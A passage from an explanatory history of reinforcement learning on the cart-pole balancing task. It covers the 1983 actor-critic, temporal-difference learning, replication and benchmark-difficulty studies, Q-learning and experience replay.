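| C | 0.200 | −0.100 | −0.200 |

The agent now favours left in all three. So far the critic has made no difference to the actor, which received the same −1 it would have got directly from the environment.

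The second episode also starts in A. This time the agent pushes left and the system enters D, a region it has never visited. The noise results in a push to the right, which leads to C. There the agent pushes left and the system returns to D.

| Step | Region entered | Prediction p | Calculation of r̂ | r̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | −0.064 | | |
| 1 | D | 0 | 0.95 × 0 + 0.064 | +0.064 |
| 2 | C | −0.100 | 0.95 × (−0.100) − 0 | −0.095 |
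| 3 | D | −0.0095 | 0.95 × (−0.0095) + 0.100 | +0.091 |

At step 2 the pole is still up and the reward is zero, but entering C gives an error of −0.095. The actor's weight for D drops from 0 to −0.019, so the agent will push left the next time it is in D. The prediction for D drops to −0.0095, which will slightly discourage pushes that lead into D. At step 3 leaving C gives a positive error, which strengthens the left push made in C. BOXES would have learned nothing from these three steps.

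The traces also assign some credit and blame wrongly. At step 2, the left push in A gets part of the blame for entering C, which slightly more than cancels what it gained a step earlier. Like Michie's beads, the traces assign more responsibility to more recent actions. This is only a guess, and it takes more visits to correct the errors.

### Moving the blame to the right push

The prediction of −0.1 for C is a first estimate. If the pole always falls straight after C, each further fall moves the prediction a tenth of the remaining way to −1. It drops to −0.19, then −0.271, and reaches about −0.65 after ten falls. Once it reaches −1, a fall from C gives r̂ = −1 + 0 + 1 = 0, and the program learns nothing more from it. By then, the program assigns the blame to whatever push led into C.

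In the episode of nine pushes to the right, the sixth push makes the fall unavoidable, and pushing left afterwards only delays it to the eleventh step. If the critic has learned accurate predictions for an agent that pushes left after the sixth push and otherwise balances well, its prediction is close to 0 after the fifth push and −0.95⁴, or −0.81, after the sixth. The sixth push gives r̂ = 0.95 × (−0.81) − 0 = −0.77. Every later push gives r̂ = 0, as does the fall itself, because the critic had already predicted it. BOXES could identify the sixth push as the mistake only by averaging over many episodes.

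This is the ideal case. With 162 regions, several successive states often fall in the same region, so the critic must give them the same prediction.

The critic changes when the feedback arrives but not how much there is in total. If the predictions stay fixed during an episode, adding up the discounted errors gives:

r̂(t+1) + γr̂(t+2) + γ²r̂(t+3) + … = G_t − p(t)

When the errors are added up, each prediction after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels out. The sum is the return minus the first prediction. Later pushes can't change that prediction, so pushes that increase the return increase the sum by the same amount, even if the predictions are wrong.

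Barto describes the division of labour between actor and critic in terms borrowed from Paul Werbos, who worked on related methods. The actor has only a tactical objective, to get the best immediate signal from the critic. If the critic predicts well, the actor also meets the strategic objective of a high long-term return. However, this explanation assumes that the policy stays fixed while the critic learns to predict its results. In the 1983 program the actor keeps changing its policy, so the critic's predictions are always somewhat out of date.

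### Results over a hundred episodes

According to Politis and Licata, BOXES averaged about 4,000 steps before failure after about 100 episodes in Barto's simulation. Rosen, Goodwin and Vidal report in *Learning by State Recurrence Detection* that the actor and critic together balanced the pole for more than 60,000 steps before the end of the hundredth episode. A ratio of the two numbers would be misleading, because the first is an average and the second is a length that the program reached at least once.

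Rosen and his colleagues, at the University of California, Los Angeles, made a cleaner comparison. They ran the actor with and without the critic, ten times each, for 100 episodes of up to 500,000 steps. By the end, the actor alone averaged 1,578 steps before failure, and the actor with the critic averaged 131,297. The actor followed the same rules in both cases, so the difference came from the critic.

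Results varied widely between runs. For the actor alone, averages over the last ten episodes ranged from 607 to 15,459 steps, so the figure of 1,578 could easily have been several times higher. Even the highest of these averages is less than an eighth of the average with the critic. For the full program, the paper reports only the average, 131,297 steps. Ten episodes with that average total about 1.3 million steps, so at most two can have reached the 500,000-step limit, and most runs had not produced a policy that balanced the pole indefinitely.

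The same experiments included another way to learn between failures without making predictions. When the system returns to a region, the pole has stayed up since the last visit, so the program strengthens the push it made there last time. With an equal bonus for every return, this method averaged 207,562 steps. With a larger bonus for quicker returns, it averaged 400,736, about three times the critic's average. Rosen and colleagues had not tuned any of the programs, so the ranking might have changed with other constants.

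The bonus works because a well-balanced pole keeps returning to the same few regions. They compared the task to juggling, where the only aim is to keep the balls in the air. In a maze, returning to the same place would signal failure, so they suggested punishing repetition in tasks that have a goal to reach. The designer therefore has to know which kind of task it is. The critic can work in both kinds because it needs only the reward.

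### The Michigan replication

Politis and Licata tested the program at the Environmental Research Institute of Michigan and reported their results in October 1983. They wrote their own simulation, although the University of Massachusetts had given them its program. In a typical run, the pole stayed up for more than 10,000 steps in the 28th episode, and the computer then stopped the run. Other runs with different random numbers gave very similar learning curves.

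They also found an error in the Massachusetts program, but did not say what it was. After they corrected it, the program could no longer learn, because the pole reached its limit within a single interval between decisions. They solved this by lengthening the pole from 0.25 metres to 10 metres and left the other settings unchanged. (In their equations, 10 metres is the half-length, so the full pole is 20 metres long.) A shorter interval would also have worked, but the long pole let them try a wider range of intervals.

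No controller could balance a pole that falls before the next decision, so the failure came from the simulated task and not from the learning rules. The error does cast doubt on the exact numbers from the Massachusetts program. The Michigan result can't simply replace them, because a longer pole falls more slowly. With a half-length of 10 metres and a track of the usual length, an agent that only pushes right lasts about 0.7 seconds. That is about 28 decisions at the shortest interval they used, compared with nine for the one-metre pole at 0.02 seconds. In one respect the long pole is harder to balance, because the cart has to travel further to get underneath it on a track of the same length.

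Selfridge, Sutton and Barto provided better evidence in 1985, in *Training and Tracking in Robotics*. They used the same learning method and 162 regions, with a one-metre pole and 0.02 seconds between decisions. A typical run took about 70 episodes to reach one that lasted 10,000 steps, or 3.3 minutes. The method works on a pole of ordinary length, although it needed more than twice as many episodes as in Michigan. These results and the Los Angeles experiments are consistent with the main finding of 1983, but cast doubt on the precise size of the improvement.

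Politis and Licata also varied the time between decisions. At 0.025 or 0.05 seconds, the program reached 10,000 steps by about the thirtieth episode. It learned more slowly as the interval grew, showed only slight progress after 50 episodes at 0.15 seconds, and failed to learn at 0.2 seconds. At that interval, pushing repeatedly in one direction ends the episode after only about four decisions.

The constants Barto and his colleagues chose worked best at 0.025 seconds. At 0.1 seconds, other values worked better, including a discount factor of 0.85. The designer therefore had to match the learning rules to the timing of the task, even though the program received no equations.

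Barto had suggested that noise might help by taking the system to more regions sooner, but in the Michigan tests, strong noise slowed learning. Politis and Licata thought it could also knock a trained system out of the cycle of regions in which it kept the pole balanced.

By the time the program had balanced the pole for 10,000 steps, it had visited only 78 of the 162 regions, and it returned to two of them far more than to the rest. A long episode is therefore evidence of good control in the regions the program visited often, but not of an ability to recover from an unusual position, since it had never entered the other 84 regions.

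Politis and Licata also questioned the habit of counting episodes. A program with long early episodes may reach 10,000 steps in fewer attempts than another and still need more practice. They preferred to add up the simulated time of all the episodes before the successful one:

T_L = T_S × (SF_1 + SF_2 + … + SF_{N−1})

T_S is the interval between decisions, SF_j is the number of steps in episode j, and N is the episode in which the program succeeds. By this measure, a failure after 4,000 steps counts a hundred times as much as a failure after 40, whereas the two count equally in a tally of episodes.

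### Checkers and neurons

A checkers program that Arthur Samuel described in 1959 used a forerunner of the critic's method. A program can easily credit the moves that make up a triple jump, but as Samuel observed, it is much harder to work out which earlier moves made the jump possible. His program scored each position and adjusted that score using the scores of later positions in the game, so a position that led to strong ones gained value long before anyone had won. Selfridge and colleagues described the critic's method as similar to Samuel's, with refinements by Sutton.

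The other source was a hypothesis that A. Harry Klopf proposed in 1972 and again in his 1982 book *The Hedonistic Neuron*. He suggested that a single neuron adjusts itself to receive certain inputs as often as possible and others as rarely as possible. In the version that Politis and Licata describe, a connection becomes stronger if activity in it is followed by more activity in the same connection. The effect fades exponentially as the delay between the two grows, as the eligibility does in the 1983 program.

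Klopf contrasted this maximising with homeostasis, in which a system acts to keep some quantity at a set level, as a thermostat does. Adaline and Donaldson's machine changed until their output matched a teacher's. Barto explains that a maximising system has to explore because it has no such target to compare itself with.

### Temporal-difference learning

Sutton studied the critic's rule further in his doctoral dissertation, *Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (1984). Sutton (1988) then separated the rule from the actor and from pole balancing, presented it as a general way to learn predictions, and named it temporal-difference learning. It compares each prediction with the next one, whereas conventional methods compare a prediction with what eventually happens.

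Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of rain on Saturday at 50% on Monday and at 75% on Tuesday. A conventional learner keeps Monday's forecast until the weekend and then compares it with the weather. A temporal-difference learner raises its estimate for Monday's conditions on Tuesday, on the grounds that the later forecast is probably better informed. In its simplest form, without traces, the rule is:

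V(S_t) ← V(S_t) + α [R_{t+1} + γV(S_{t+1}) − V(S_t)]

V is the estimated value of a state, α is the size of the correction, and the expression in square brackets is the same error as r̂. Researchers had used such methods for almost thirty years with little understanding of why they worked. Sutton proved that the predictions settle on the right values in some special cases. His proofs covered only prediction, not whether an actor and a critic learning together would settle on a good policy.

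Part of the theory came from dynamic programming, the method Bellman had used for the two-armed bandit. Barto traces this connection to work by Werbos from 1977 onwards and by Christopher Watkins in 1989. Dynamic programming calculates the value of a state from the values of the states that can follow it:

v(s) = Σ P(s′ | s) [r + γv(s′)]

P(s′ | s) is the probability that state s′ follows state s under the current policy, and r is the reward for that transition. Suppose half of all visits to a region end in a fall at the next step, and the other half lead to a region with a value of −0.2. With γ = 0.95, the first region has a value of 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 0.95 × (−0.2), or −0.595.

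This calculation requires the probabilities, which a program without the equations of motion does not have. A temporal-difference learner moves its estimate a little towards −1 after each fall and a little towards −0.19 after each escape. Since falls and escapes are equally common, the estimate ends up fluctuating around −0.595. The critic thus approximates from experience what dynamic programming calculates from a model. Watkins used this connection to develop a method that learns the values of actions and needs no separate actor.

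In 1995 Barto noted a remarkable similarity between the critic's behaviour and that of certain dopamine-releasing brain cells, which Wolfram Schultz had been studying. He warned against treating the actor as a whole animal and the critic as something outside it, because he thought an animal probably contains many such learning systems, only some of which control its movements directly.

In *Looking Back on the Actor–Critic Architecture* (2021), Barto, Sutton and Anderson described the ideas behind their 1983 project and some aspects of the paper that its main contributions had overshadowed. In March 2025, the Association for Computing Machinery announced that Barto and Sutton had won the 2024 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science, for their work on reinforcement learning.

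## 1985 to 1993: changing the task and asking how hard it was

By 1985 the actor and critic could balance one pole on one track. Selfridge and colleagues argued that a program that is told only what to achieve and can discover how is more powerful than one that needs fuller instructions. They tested this by changing the pole, the track and finally the goal, while keeping the learning rule the same. The program had to adapt to each change on its own.

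### Heavier poles and shorter tracks

They first trained the program, with its 162 regions, until it balanced the standard pole for 10,000 steps. Then they changed the equipment and counted how many more times it failed before reaching 10,000 steps again. For comparison, they trained the program on each new task from scratch.

| Final task | Failures from scratch | Failures with easier tasks first |
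|---|---|---|
| Pole ten times as heavy (1 kg) | 86 | 68 + 20 = 88 |
| Pole with two-thirds of the length and mass | 119 | 67 + 6 = 73 |
| Track of 2 m, after 4.8 m, 4 m and 3 m | more than 250 | 64 + 4 + 9 + 5 = 82 |

A program that could already balance the light pole learned to balance the heavy one after 20 more failures, while a program with no earlier training needed 86. When the failures with the light pole are included, the two totals are about the same. With the short pole and the short track, starting on an easier task reduced the total number of failures, even including those on the easier task.

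Experience carried over because many states need the same push in both tasks. Selfridge and colleagues also blamed the all-or-nothing failure signal for the slow start on hard tasks. A poor policy can improve a little without delaying the fall, so the learner gets hardly any sign that it has improved. They called this the "mesa phenomenon", after the flat-topped hills where a climber finds no slope to follow. Training on an easier task first gives the learner a better policy before the hard task begins. The designer has to know which tasks are easier but doesn't need to know how to solve any of them.

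In another test they replaced the pushes of +10 and −10 newtons with +12 and −8, or with +8 and −12, which is roughly like tilting the track. A program trained on one tilt did badly on the other. After they switched the tilt several times and retrained the program each time, it found a single set of pushes that balanced the pole on either tilt without failing.

### A penalty for the upright pole

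The last test changed the goal. A balanced pole tends to stay close to vertical, and the program spent 22% of its time within one degree of vertical. Selfridge and colleagues added a penalty for being in this range, a tenth as large as the penalty for failure. The program cut its time there to 8% without being told how. A larger penalty reduced the time further, but the program then failed more often because the penalty for hitting the end of the track was now smaller by comparison.

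Suppose a failure carries a penalty of 1, each step in the band carries a penalty of p, and the discount factor is 0.95. A failure ends the episode, so a program that fails receives no further penalties. A program that balances for ever and spends a fraction f of its steps in the band receives a total discounted penalty of about 20 × p × f, because 1 / (1 − 0.95) is 20. With p = 0.1, the total is 0.44 for a program in the band 22% of the time and 0.16 for one there 8% of the time, both less than the penalty for failing. With p = 0.25, the first total rises to 1.10, so that program would do better to fail at once.

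The program can't avoid the band altogether. *Reinforcement Control with Hierarchical Backpropagated Adaptive Critics* (Jameson, 1990) points out that a cart holding its pole at a constant angle θ has to accelerate at g tan θ. With the pole leaning two degrees, a cart starting from rest in the middle would reach the end of the track in under four seconds. To turn the cart back, the program has to let the pole swing through the band to the other side.

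A single push to a pole at rest turns it by about a third of a degree per step, so crossing the two-degree band takes six steps. With p = 0.1, the total penalty for crossing is 0.53, less than the penalty for failing. With p = 0.2, it is 1.06, more than the penalty for hitting the end of the track. A pole swinging twice as fast crosses in three steps, so failing brings the smaller penalty only when p exceeds 0.35. The designers wanted the pole to stay up regardless, but their two penalties specified only how much worse a failure was than a step in the band.

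### Replacing the regions with a network

The program learned to meet these goals, but its designers had already solved part of the problem by dividing the states into regions. In his doctoral dissertation, *Learning and Problem Solving with Multilayer Connectionist Systems*, Anderson (1986) pointed out that choosing the size and shape of the regions means choosing the features that describe the state to the program. Michie and Chambers had proposed splitting a region when neither push proved better there, and merging regions that needed the same push.

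Anderson wanted the program to form its own features. He gave the actor and the critic a small neural network each, with five inputs: the four state variables, rescaled to run from about 0 to 1, and a constant of 0.5. Between the inputs and the output he placed five "hidden" units. The critic computes its prediction v in two stages:

y_i = g(Σ a_ij x_j), where g(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

v = Σ b_i x_i + Σ c_i y_i

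The x_j are the inputs and the y_i are the outputs of the hidden units. The function g maps any sum into the range from 0 to 1. There are 35 weights, written a, b and c, which start at small random values. The actor's network has the same shape but also passes its final sum through g, and the result p is the probability of pushing right.

To train the hidden units, Anderson adapted back-propagation, a method that gives each hidden unit a share of the output's error according to its influence on the output. Back-propagation normally needs the right answer to calculate that error. For the critic, Anderson used the temporal-difference error r̂ instead. For the actor he used:

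r̂ × (q − p)

where q is 1 after a push to the right and 0 after a push to the left. If p is 0.9, a push to the right gives q − p = 0.1 and a push to the left gives −0.9. Unusual pushes therefore change the weights most.

Anderson ran each version ten times, for 500,000 steps per run. A year later, in *Strategy Learning with Multilayer Connectionist Representations*, Anderson repeated the comparison with better constants. "One layer" in the table means a network without hidden units.

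| Program | Average failures per run | Steps per episode at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Random pushes | 40,000 | 12 |
| One layer, 1986 | 30,593 | about 30 |
| Two layers, 1986 | 10,983 | about 11,000 |
| One layer, 1987 | 27,000 | 16 |
| Two layers, 1987 | 8,000 | 120,000 |

The last figure corresponds to 40 minutes of balancing. The networks could learn the task without ready-made regions, but they needed thousands of failures, whereas the program with regions had typically needed about 70.

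The regions account for only part of that difference, because Anderson had made the task harder in other ways. His episodes started from random states, some close to failure, rather than from an upright pole at rest. He also left out the eligibility traces, because in early tests an actor with traces had learned fairly well without a critic, and he wanted to study hidden units in a program that needed a critic. He said he wasn't aiming for the fastest learning.

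Anderson's rescaling of the inputs removed another hint. When zero means "upright" and "centred", a rule learned for a pole leaning right automatically gives the opposite push for a pole leaning left. On Anderson's scale, every variable is 0.5 when the pole is upright and the system is centred and at rest, so the network has to learn where the middle is.

### Why a line is enough for the policy but not for the values

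The actor has to divide the states into two groups, one for each push. For leans of up to 12 degrees, a straight boundary can separate the groups, so the actor can choose a push from the sign of a weighted sum of the state variables.

The critic's predictions, by contrast, should be highest when the pole is upright and lower when it is leaning and falling to either side. A weighted sum can't form a peak, because it changes at the same rate everywhere. Its value for an upright pole is always halfway between its values for equal leans to the left and right. If the correct prediction for both leans is −0.8, the weighted sum also gives −0.8 for the upright pole.

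One hidden unit is enough to solve this. Suppose its output rises from 0 to 1 as the pole moves from a left lean to vertical, and then stays at 1. The table shows, with made-up weights, how this output could combine with a direct connection from the angle.

| Pole | Direct connection | Hidden unit | Constant | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12° left | 0 | 0 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Vertical | −0.8 | 1.6 | −0.8 | 0 |
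| 12° right | −1.6 | 1.6 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

In the trained critic that Anderson examined most closely, only one hidden unit worked this way. The other four had weights similar to one another and contributed little. The critic without hidden units had learned almost the same negative prediction for every state, so its actor learned only from the last push before each fall, which often hadn't caused the fall.

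Hidden units mattered much less to the actor than to the critic. When Anderson gave them only to the critic, the actor still learned a good policy, though more slowly. The earlier design with 162 regions had not needed hidden units, because a separate weight for each region lets the predictions vary in any way from one region to the next.

### From the pole to a spacecraft

A policy this simple can also be written as a few readable rules. Sammut and Michie (1991), in *Controlling a Black-Box Simulation of a Spacecraft*, used this when a commercial client asked them to control a simulated satellite. The client supplied the simulation only in compiled form, so that they could not look up the equations.

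BOXES itself learned only to balance the pole. After a single training run, it performed well in just a small part of the state space, so Sammut and Michie pooled the policies from many runs and simplified the result into a list of rules. The controller first checks whether the pole's angular velocity is outside certain limits and, if so, pushes accordingly. Otherwise it checks the pole's angle, then the cart's velocity, then the cart's position. The list had the same logical structure as one that another researcher had derived from the equations of motion.

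Sammut and Michie guessed that a list of rules like the one for the pole would work for the satellite. The satellite started ten degrees off on each of its three axes, and the controller had to bring it within three degrees and almost stop its rotation. The pole rules checked the most urgent variables first, so Sammut and Michie began with the axis on which the satellite drifted fastest. For each axis, the rules checked the rate of rotation and then the angle.

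| Rules for the satellite | Time to bring it under control | Propellant used |
|---|---|---|
| One list for all three axes | 8,700 s | 11.2 units |
| A separate list for each axis | 4,090 s | 7.68 units |
| Separate lists, with gentler thrusts or none | 5,290 s | 1.66 units |

The client told them that their controller slightly outperformed its own, which engineers had designed with full knowledge of the equations.

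This success came from adapting rules learned on the pole, not from a program learning to control a satellite. Two people applied the form of the rules to the satellite, chose the limits and revised the result over less than two days. The analogy misled them at first. Checking the variables one after another makes sense for a pole and cart, but it let the satellite fire only one thruster at a time. They noticed the mistake because they knew the three axes could be controlled separately.

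### A search that ignores individual pushes

Some researchers extended the pole-balancing programs, while others asked whether the task was hard enough to prove anything about them. The 1983 program was based on the idea that a learner must work out which push caused a failure. *Genetic Reinforcement Learning for Neurocontrol Problems* (Whitley, Dominic and colleagues, 1993) tested a method without this step. Anderson was a co-author, and the team used his network for the actor.

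Their genetic algorithm keeps a population of networks, each stored as a list of 35 weights. It starts with random weights and lets each network control the pole for one episode. It ranks the networks by how long they last, then repeats three steps:

- It picks two networks, favouring those with high ranks.
- It makes a new network by combining their weights, or by adding random amounts to the weights of the first.
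- It tests the new network for one episode and puts it in the population in place of the lowest-ranked one.

With a population of 100, the search found a network that balanced the pole for 120,000 steps in all 50 runs, after an average of 4,097 episodes. The actor and critic succeeded in 33 of 50 runs, and those 33 took an average of 5,433 episodes. Whitley and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in speed, but that comparison leaves out the 17 runs in which the actor and critic failed.

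Whitley and colleagues also raised the failure limit from 12 degrees to 74. Most episodes then began in states from which no controller could save the pole. The genetic search still succeeded every time, after about 19,000 episodes on average, while the actor and critic succeeded once in 50 runs. They suggested that a critic has trouble learning to predict failure when most starting states lead to it anyway.

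Whitley and colleagues also tested each successful network from 625 random starting states, counting how often it kept the pole up for 1,000 steps. Networks from the genetic search succeeded from 297 states on average, compared with 192 for those trained with a critic. Requiring four consecutive successful episodes before the search stopped raised its average to more than 350, but the same requirement did not improve the networks trained with a critic.

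The genetic algorithm uses only the length of each episode. It gets no record of which states the system passed through or which pushes the network made. Since it did at least as well as the critic, success at pole balancing with these networks doesn't show that a program has solved the problem of credit assignment.

### Guessing the weights

Geva and Sitte (1993), in *A cartpole experiment benchmark for trainable controllers*, took the argument further by replacing learning with random guessing. They found that a program could quickly discover good controllers by guessing their weights, and that these controllers worked from a wide range of starting states. They reviewed the published learning methods and saw no clear evidence that most did better than guessing.

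kvfrans, in *simple algoritms for solving cartpole*, gives the procedure in a few lines of code. The program draws four random numbers between −1 and 1, uses them as the weights of a linear controller for one episode, and keeps the best set so far. It stops when a set reaches the time limit.

In *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing*, Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020) tested 10,000 random linear controllers, each in 20 episodes of up to 200 steps. More than 3% of them averaged over 195 steps, which counts as solving that version of the task. If a guess succeeds with probability p, the average number of guesses needed is 1/p, and the chance of at least one success in N guesses is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p = 0.03, it takes about 33 guesses on average, and the chance of success within 100 guesses is 95%.

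In 2008, Gomez, Schmidhuber and Miikkulainen set a stricter test, in which the controller had to balance the pole for 100,000 steps, starting from a lean of four degrees. Guessing took 199 attempts on average. They compared it with twelve learning methods, and only their own was quicker, taking 98. Anderson's actor and critic took 189,500. But they had adapted his program to a task with pushes of variable strength, and it had needed only thousands of episodes in his own experiments, so the gap is partly due to the change of task.

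Guessing a network's weights can keep the pole up for longer than pushing at random. In *The Difficulty of Cartpole*, nickjalbert (2020) tried each method 2,000 times. The best episode with random pushes lasted 104 steps, while 50 of the 2,000 untrained networks reached the limit of 200. Random pushes soon topple the pole. A network with random weights responds to a given state the same way every time, and some of these fixed responses happen to balance the pole.

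### How many weight settings work

The linear controller shows why good guesses are so common. Brownlee (2005), in *The Pole Balancing Problem*, writes it in a form equivalent to this one, for a push of 10 newtons:

F = 10 × sign(k₁x + k₂ẋ + k₃θ + k₄θ̇)

Only the sign of the sum matters, so doubling all four weights changes nothing. What counts is their size relative to one another.

For small angles, the equations of motion link the cart's acceleration to the pole by ẍ = 9.8θ − 0.67θ̈. Suppose the controller could switch between left and right infinitely fast. It could then hold the weighted sum at zero. Combining these two facts shows that a small disturbance changes over time as e^(st), where s is a solution of:

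(k₄ − 0.67k₂)s³ + (k₃ − 0.67k₁)s² + 9.8k₂s + 9.8k₁ = 0

The disturbance dies out if all four coefficients are positive and the product of the middle two is larger than the product of the outer two. This gives five conditions:

- k₁ > 0
- k₂ > 0
- k₃ > 0.67k₁
- k₄ > 0.67k₂
- k₂k₃ > k₁k₄

None of the five conditions requires a precise value. The engineer's weights of 1, 2.41, 34.36 and 10.70 satisfy them all easily. In this idealised case, the weight on the angle could drop from 34.36 to 4.5 and the controller would still be stable.

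If a program draws each weight from a bell curve centred on zero, all four weights will be positive in one guess in 16. About a fifth of those guesses meet the other conditions, so roughly 1.2% of all guesses work, or one in 82. Oller and colleagues measured a higher share, probably because their episodes lasted only four seconds. A controller that drifts slowly towards the end of the track can pass such a short test.

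By the same reasoning, Anderson made the problem much harder when he shifted the inputs. In his version, all five inputs, including the constant, are 0.5 when the pole is upright and at rest, so a linear controller's sum there is half the total of its five weights. The boundary between left and right passes through that state only if the weights add up to zero, and few random guesses come close. With unshifted inputs and no constant, the boundary passes through the upright state whatever the weights are. Oller and colleagues likewise found that good controllers were rarer when they added a constant input.

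Jameson also thought that the control rule was not very complicated and that the main difficulty was the cart's slow motion. A push affects the pole at once, but its effect on the cart's position may matter only hundreds of steps later. In Jameson's experiments, a program with a critic succeeded in 6 of 30 runs when it made 50 decisions a second, and in 15 of 30 when it made 25. Deciding less often made the pole harder to balance, but the critic had to look fewer steps ahead.

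The objection also applies to tasks other than pole balancing. *Simple random search of static linear policies is competitive for reinforcement learning* (Mania, Guy and Recht, 2018) used random search to train linear policies that make simulated bodies walk and run. By the usual measures, the search needed as little experience as the best methods of the time. It improves its weights step by step, so it does learn rather than purely guess. Still, its success suggests that these tasks, too, had simple solutions that could be found without elaborate methods.

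### What success on an easy task can show

Geva and Sitte concluded that finding a good controller is not sufficient proof that a training method works. They were right, but the best evidence for the critic came from comparing programs on the same task. Rosen and his colleagues had run the same actor with and without a critic, and Anderson had run his networks with and without hidden units. The task's ease can't explain why one program in each comparison kept the pole up so much longer than the other.

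How easy the task is also depends on the form of the policy. A linear controller has four weights, so a random guess has a fair chance of getting them roughly right. A policy for 162 regions needs a separate setting for each. If 20 of those regions each needed one particular push, a random list would get all 20 right about once in a million attempts. The program that Selfridge and colleagues used typically needed about 70 attempts. Guessing works well when a designer has already reduced the choice to a few numbers, which for the linear controller meant knowing that a straight boundary would be enough.

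An easy task can also reveal a fault. The actor and critic failed in 17 of 50 runs, but the genetic search had shown that Anderson's network could do the task. The task's difficulty therefore didn't explain the failures, and Whitley and colleagues could look for the cause in the way the critic learned.

Researchers needed a stricter test to compare methods that all succeeded, and Geva and Sitte reformulated the problem to provide one. According to Brownlee, they recommended measuring how quickly a controller steadies the pole, how much it oscillates and how far the cart strays from the centre. Others hid the velocities from the controller or put a second pole on the cart.

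## 1989 to 2017: learning action values and adjusting the policy directly

Most pole-balancing programs written today belong to one of two families, both of which date from the years when researchers were arguing about how hard the task was. Programs in the first family learn how good each push is in each state and choose the better one. Programs in the second, called policy-gradient methods, directly adjust the policy's weights so that pushes with good results become more likely.

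### Q-learning

The first family grew out of an attempt to explain why the actor and critic of 1983 worked. Christopher Watkins recalls in *Turing Award 2025*, a page of personal history, that he met Sutton at a workshop in California in 1987, while he was working at Philips Research Laboratories in England. On the flight home he read and reread the pole-balancing paper Sutton had given him. The program seemed unrelated to any theory. In the company library he found a 1962 book on dynamic programming, a method that requires knowing every probability in advance. Watkins asked what an agent could learn if it knew none of them and met the states one at a time.

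The simplest method in his 1989 thesis is Q-learning. It keeps a number Q(s, a) for every state s and action a, which estimates the return if the agent takes that action and then acts as well as possible. After each step it changes one of these numbers:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state and α is the step size. The term max_b Q(s′, b) is the larger of the next state's two action values, one for each push. The expression in square brackets is again a temporal-difference error. If the pole has fallen, there is no next state, so the term with the maximum drops out.

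With 162 regions and two pushes, the table has 324 entries. The agent needs no separate actor, because it can look up the two entries for its current region and choose the push with the higher value.

### Two updates near a fall

Suppose the reward is −1 for a fall and 0 otherwise, with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5. In state A the pole leans left. The agent pushes right, which takes the system to state B, where the pole leans further left and is falling faster. The table so far holds these values:

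| State and push | Value |
|---|---|
| A, right | −0.05 |
| B, left | −0.10 |
| B, right | −0.60 |

The better push in B has a value of −0.10, so the error for pushing right in A is 0.9 × (−0.10) + 0.05 = −0.04. The value of pushing right in A falls from −0.05 to −0.07.

In B the agent explores by pushing right again, and the pole falls. The error is −1 + 0.60 = −0.40, and the value of pushing right in B drops from −0.60 to −0.80. The value for A doesn't change, because the update for A assumed that the agent would push left in B.

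If the rule had used the push the agent actually made in B, the value for A would have dropped to about −0.30. The 1983 critic worked more like this, since it predicted the results of whatever the actor did, including its mistakes. Q-learning is called off-policy because the policy it learns about can differ from the policy that collects the experience. It can therefore learn good values from random pushes or a clumsy human operator, as long as the experience covers enough states and pushes.

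The drawback is that the values describe an agent that never explores, so an agent that still makes one push in ten at random should keep the pole further from its limits than they suggest.

### What the proof requires

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the learned action values converge to the correct ones with probability 1. The proof requires a separate table entry for each state and action, rewards of limited size, and an agent that tries every action in every state infinitely often. For each entry, the step sizes must have an infinite sum, so that the learner can recover from any starting value, but their squares must have a finite sum, so that random variation eventually averages out. Step sizes of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on satisfy both conditions, while a constant step size fails the second.

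The steps can come in any order and don't have to be consecutive. But the proof assumes the Markov property, which doesn't hold when the pole's possible states are divided into 162 regions. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect the method to work in that program but doesn't guarantee that it will.

The proof also leaves open how the agent should explore. Watkins calls reinforcement learning half an algorithm and writes that "the other half is the control of exploration". According to Sutton, Barto and Williams (1991), in *Reinforcement Learning is Direct Adaptive Optimal Control*, the simplest approach is to usually take the action with the highest value but occasionally choose at random, less often as time passes. Another is to start with values that are too high, so that every untried action looks attractive, much as the target did in BOXES. Watkins writes that this works in a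 small problem but makes the agent explore far too much in a large one.

Sutton and colleagues were writing for control engineers, whose adaptive methods mostly make a system follow a preset course. They pointed out that the designer of a walking robot may not be able to specify how each limb should move, but can still give it the goals of going forward, staying upright and avoiding damage. Engineers had methods for such goals, but nearly all of them estimated a model of the system and then calculated a controller from it at every step. Q-learning doesn't use a model, so each step takes much less computation.

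### Replacing the table with a network

A table treats neighbouring regions as unrelated and grows quickly as the regions shrink. A neural network can instead take the four state variables as inputs and output a value for each of the two pushes. Sutton and colleagues explained how to train it. Each step gives an example for supervised learning, in which the input is the state and action and the target output is r + γ max_b Q(s′, b). Because this target is based partly on the learner's own estimates, they warned that nobody knew whether the guarantee of convergence would still hold with a network.

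Anderson, in *Q-Learning with Hidden-Unit Restarting*, tried Q-learning on the pole using a network with 20 hidden units. In 28 of 30 runs the network learned to balance the pole for 90,000 steps, or half an hour, after an average of 4,923 failures. The other two runs hadn't succeeded after 50,000 failures. Anderson then changed the program so that when the error was unusually large in a state that no hidden unit responded to strongly, it reset the least useful unit to respond to that state. With this change all 30 runs succeeded, after an average of 3,303 failures.

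The exploration schedule probably caused many of those failures. Anderson's agent chose the push with the lower value with probability 0.5 × 0.99999^t, where t is the number of steps so far. This made the first pushes completely random, and after 100,000 steps the agent was still choosing the lower-valued push 18% of the time.

In 2013, researchers at the AI company DeepMind used a larger network of this kind to learn Atari video games from the pixels on the screen, with a method called deep Q-learning, or DQN. Plaat (2020) recalls in *Learning to Play* that most people in the field had considered neural networks too slow and inaccurate for games. DQN relies on two additions that most pole-balancing versions also use.

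One is experience replay, in which the program stores each step (the state, push, reward and next state) in a memory and trains the network on a random selection from it. Without the memory, the network would train on successive states a fiftieth of a second apart, which are almost identical. Each weight in the network affects many states, so a long run of training on a pole leaning left could spoil what the network had learned about a pole leaning right. Replay mixes steps from both situations. It also uses each step many times, which matters when falls are rare.

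Replay depends on off-policy learning, because the stored steps come from older and usually worse policies. Watkins and Dayan had already discussed reusing remembered steps, and noted that an agent that replayed the same steps forever would find the best actions for that sample, which might differ from the best ones for the environment.

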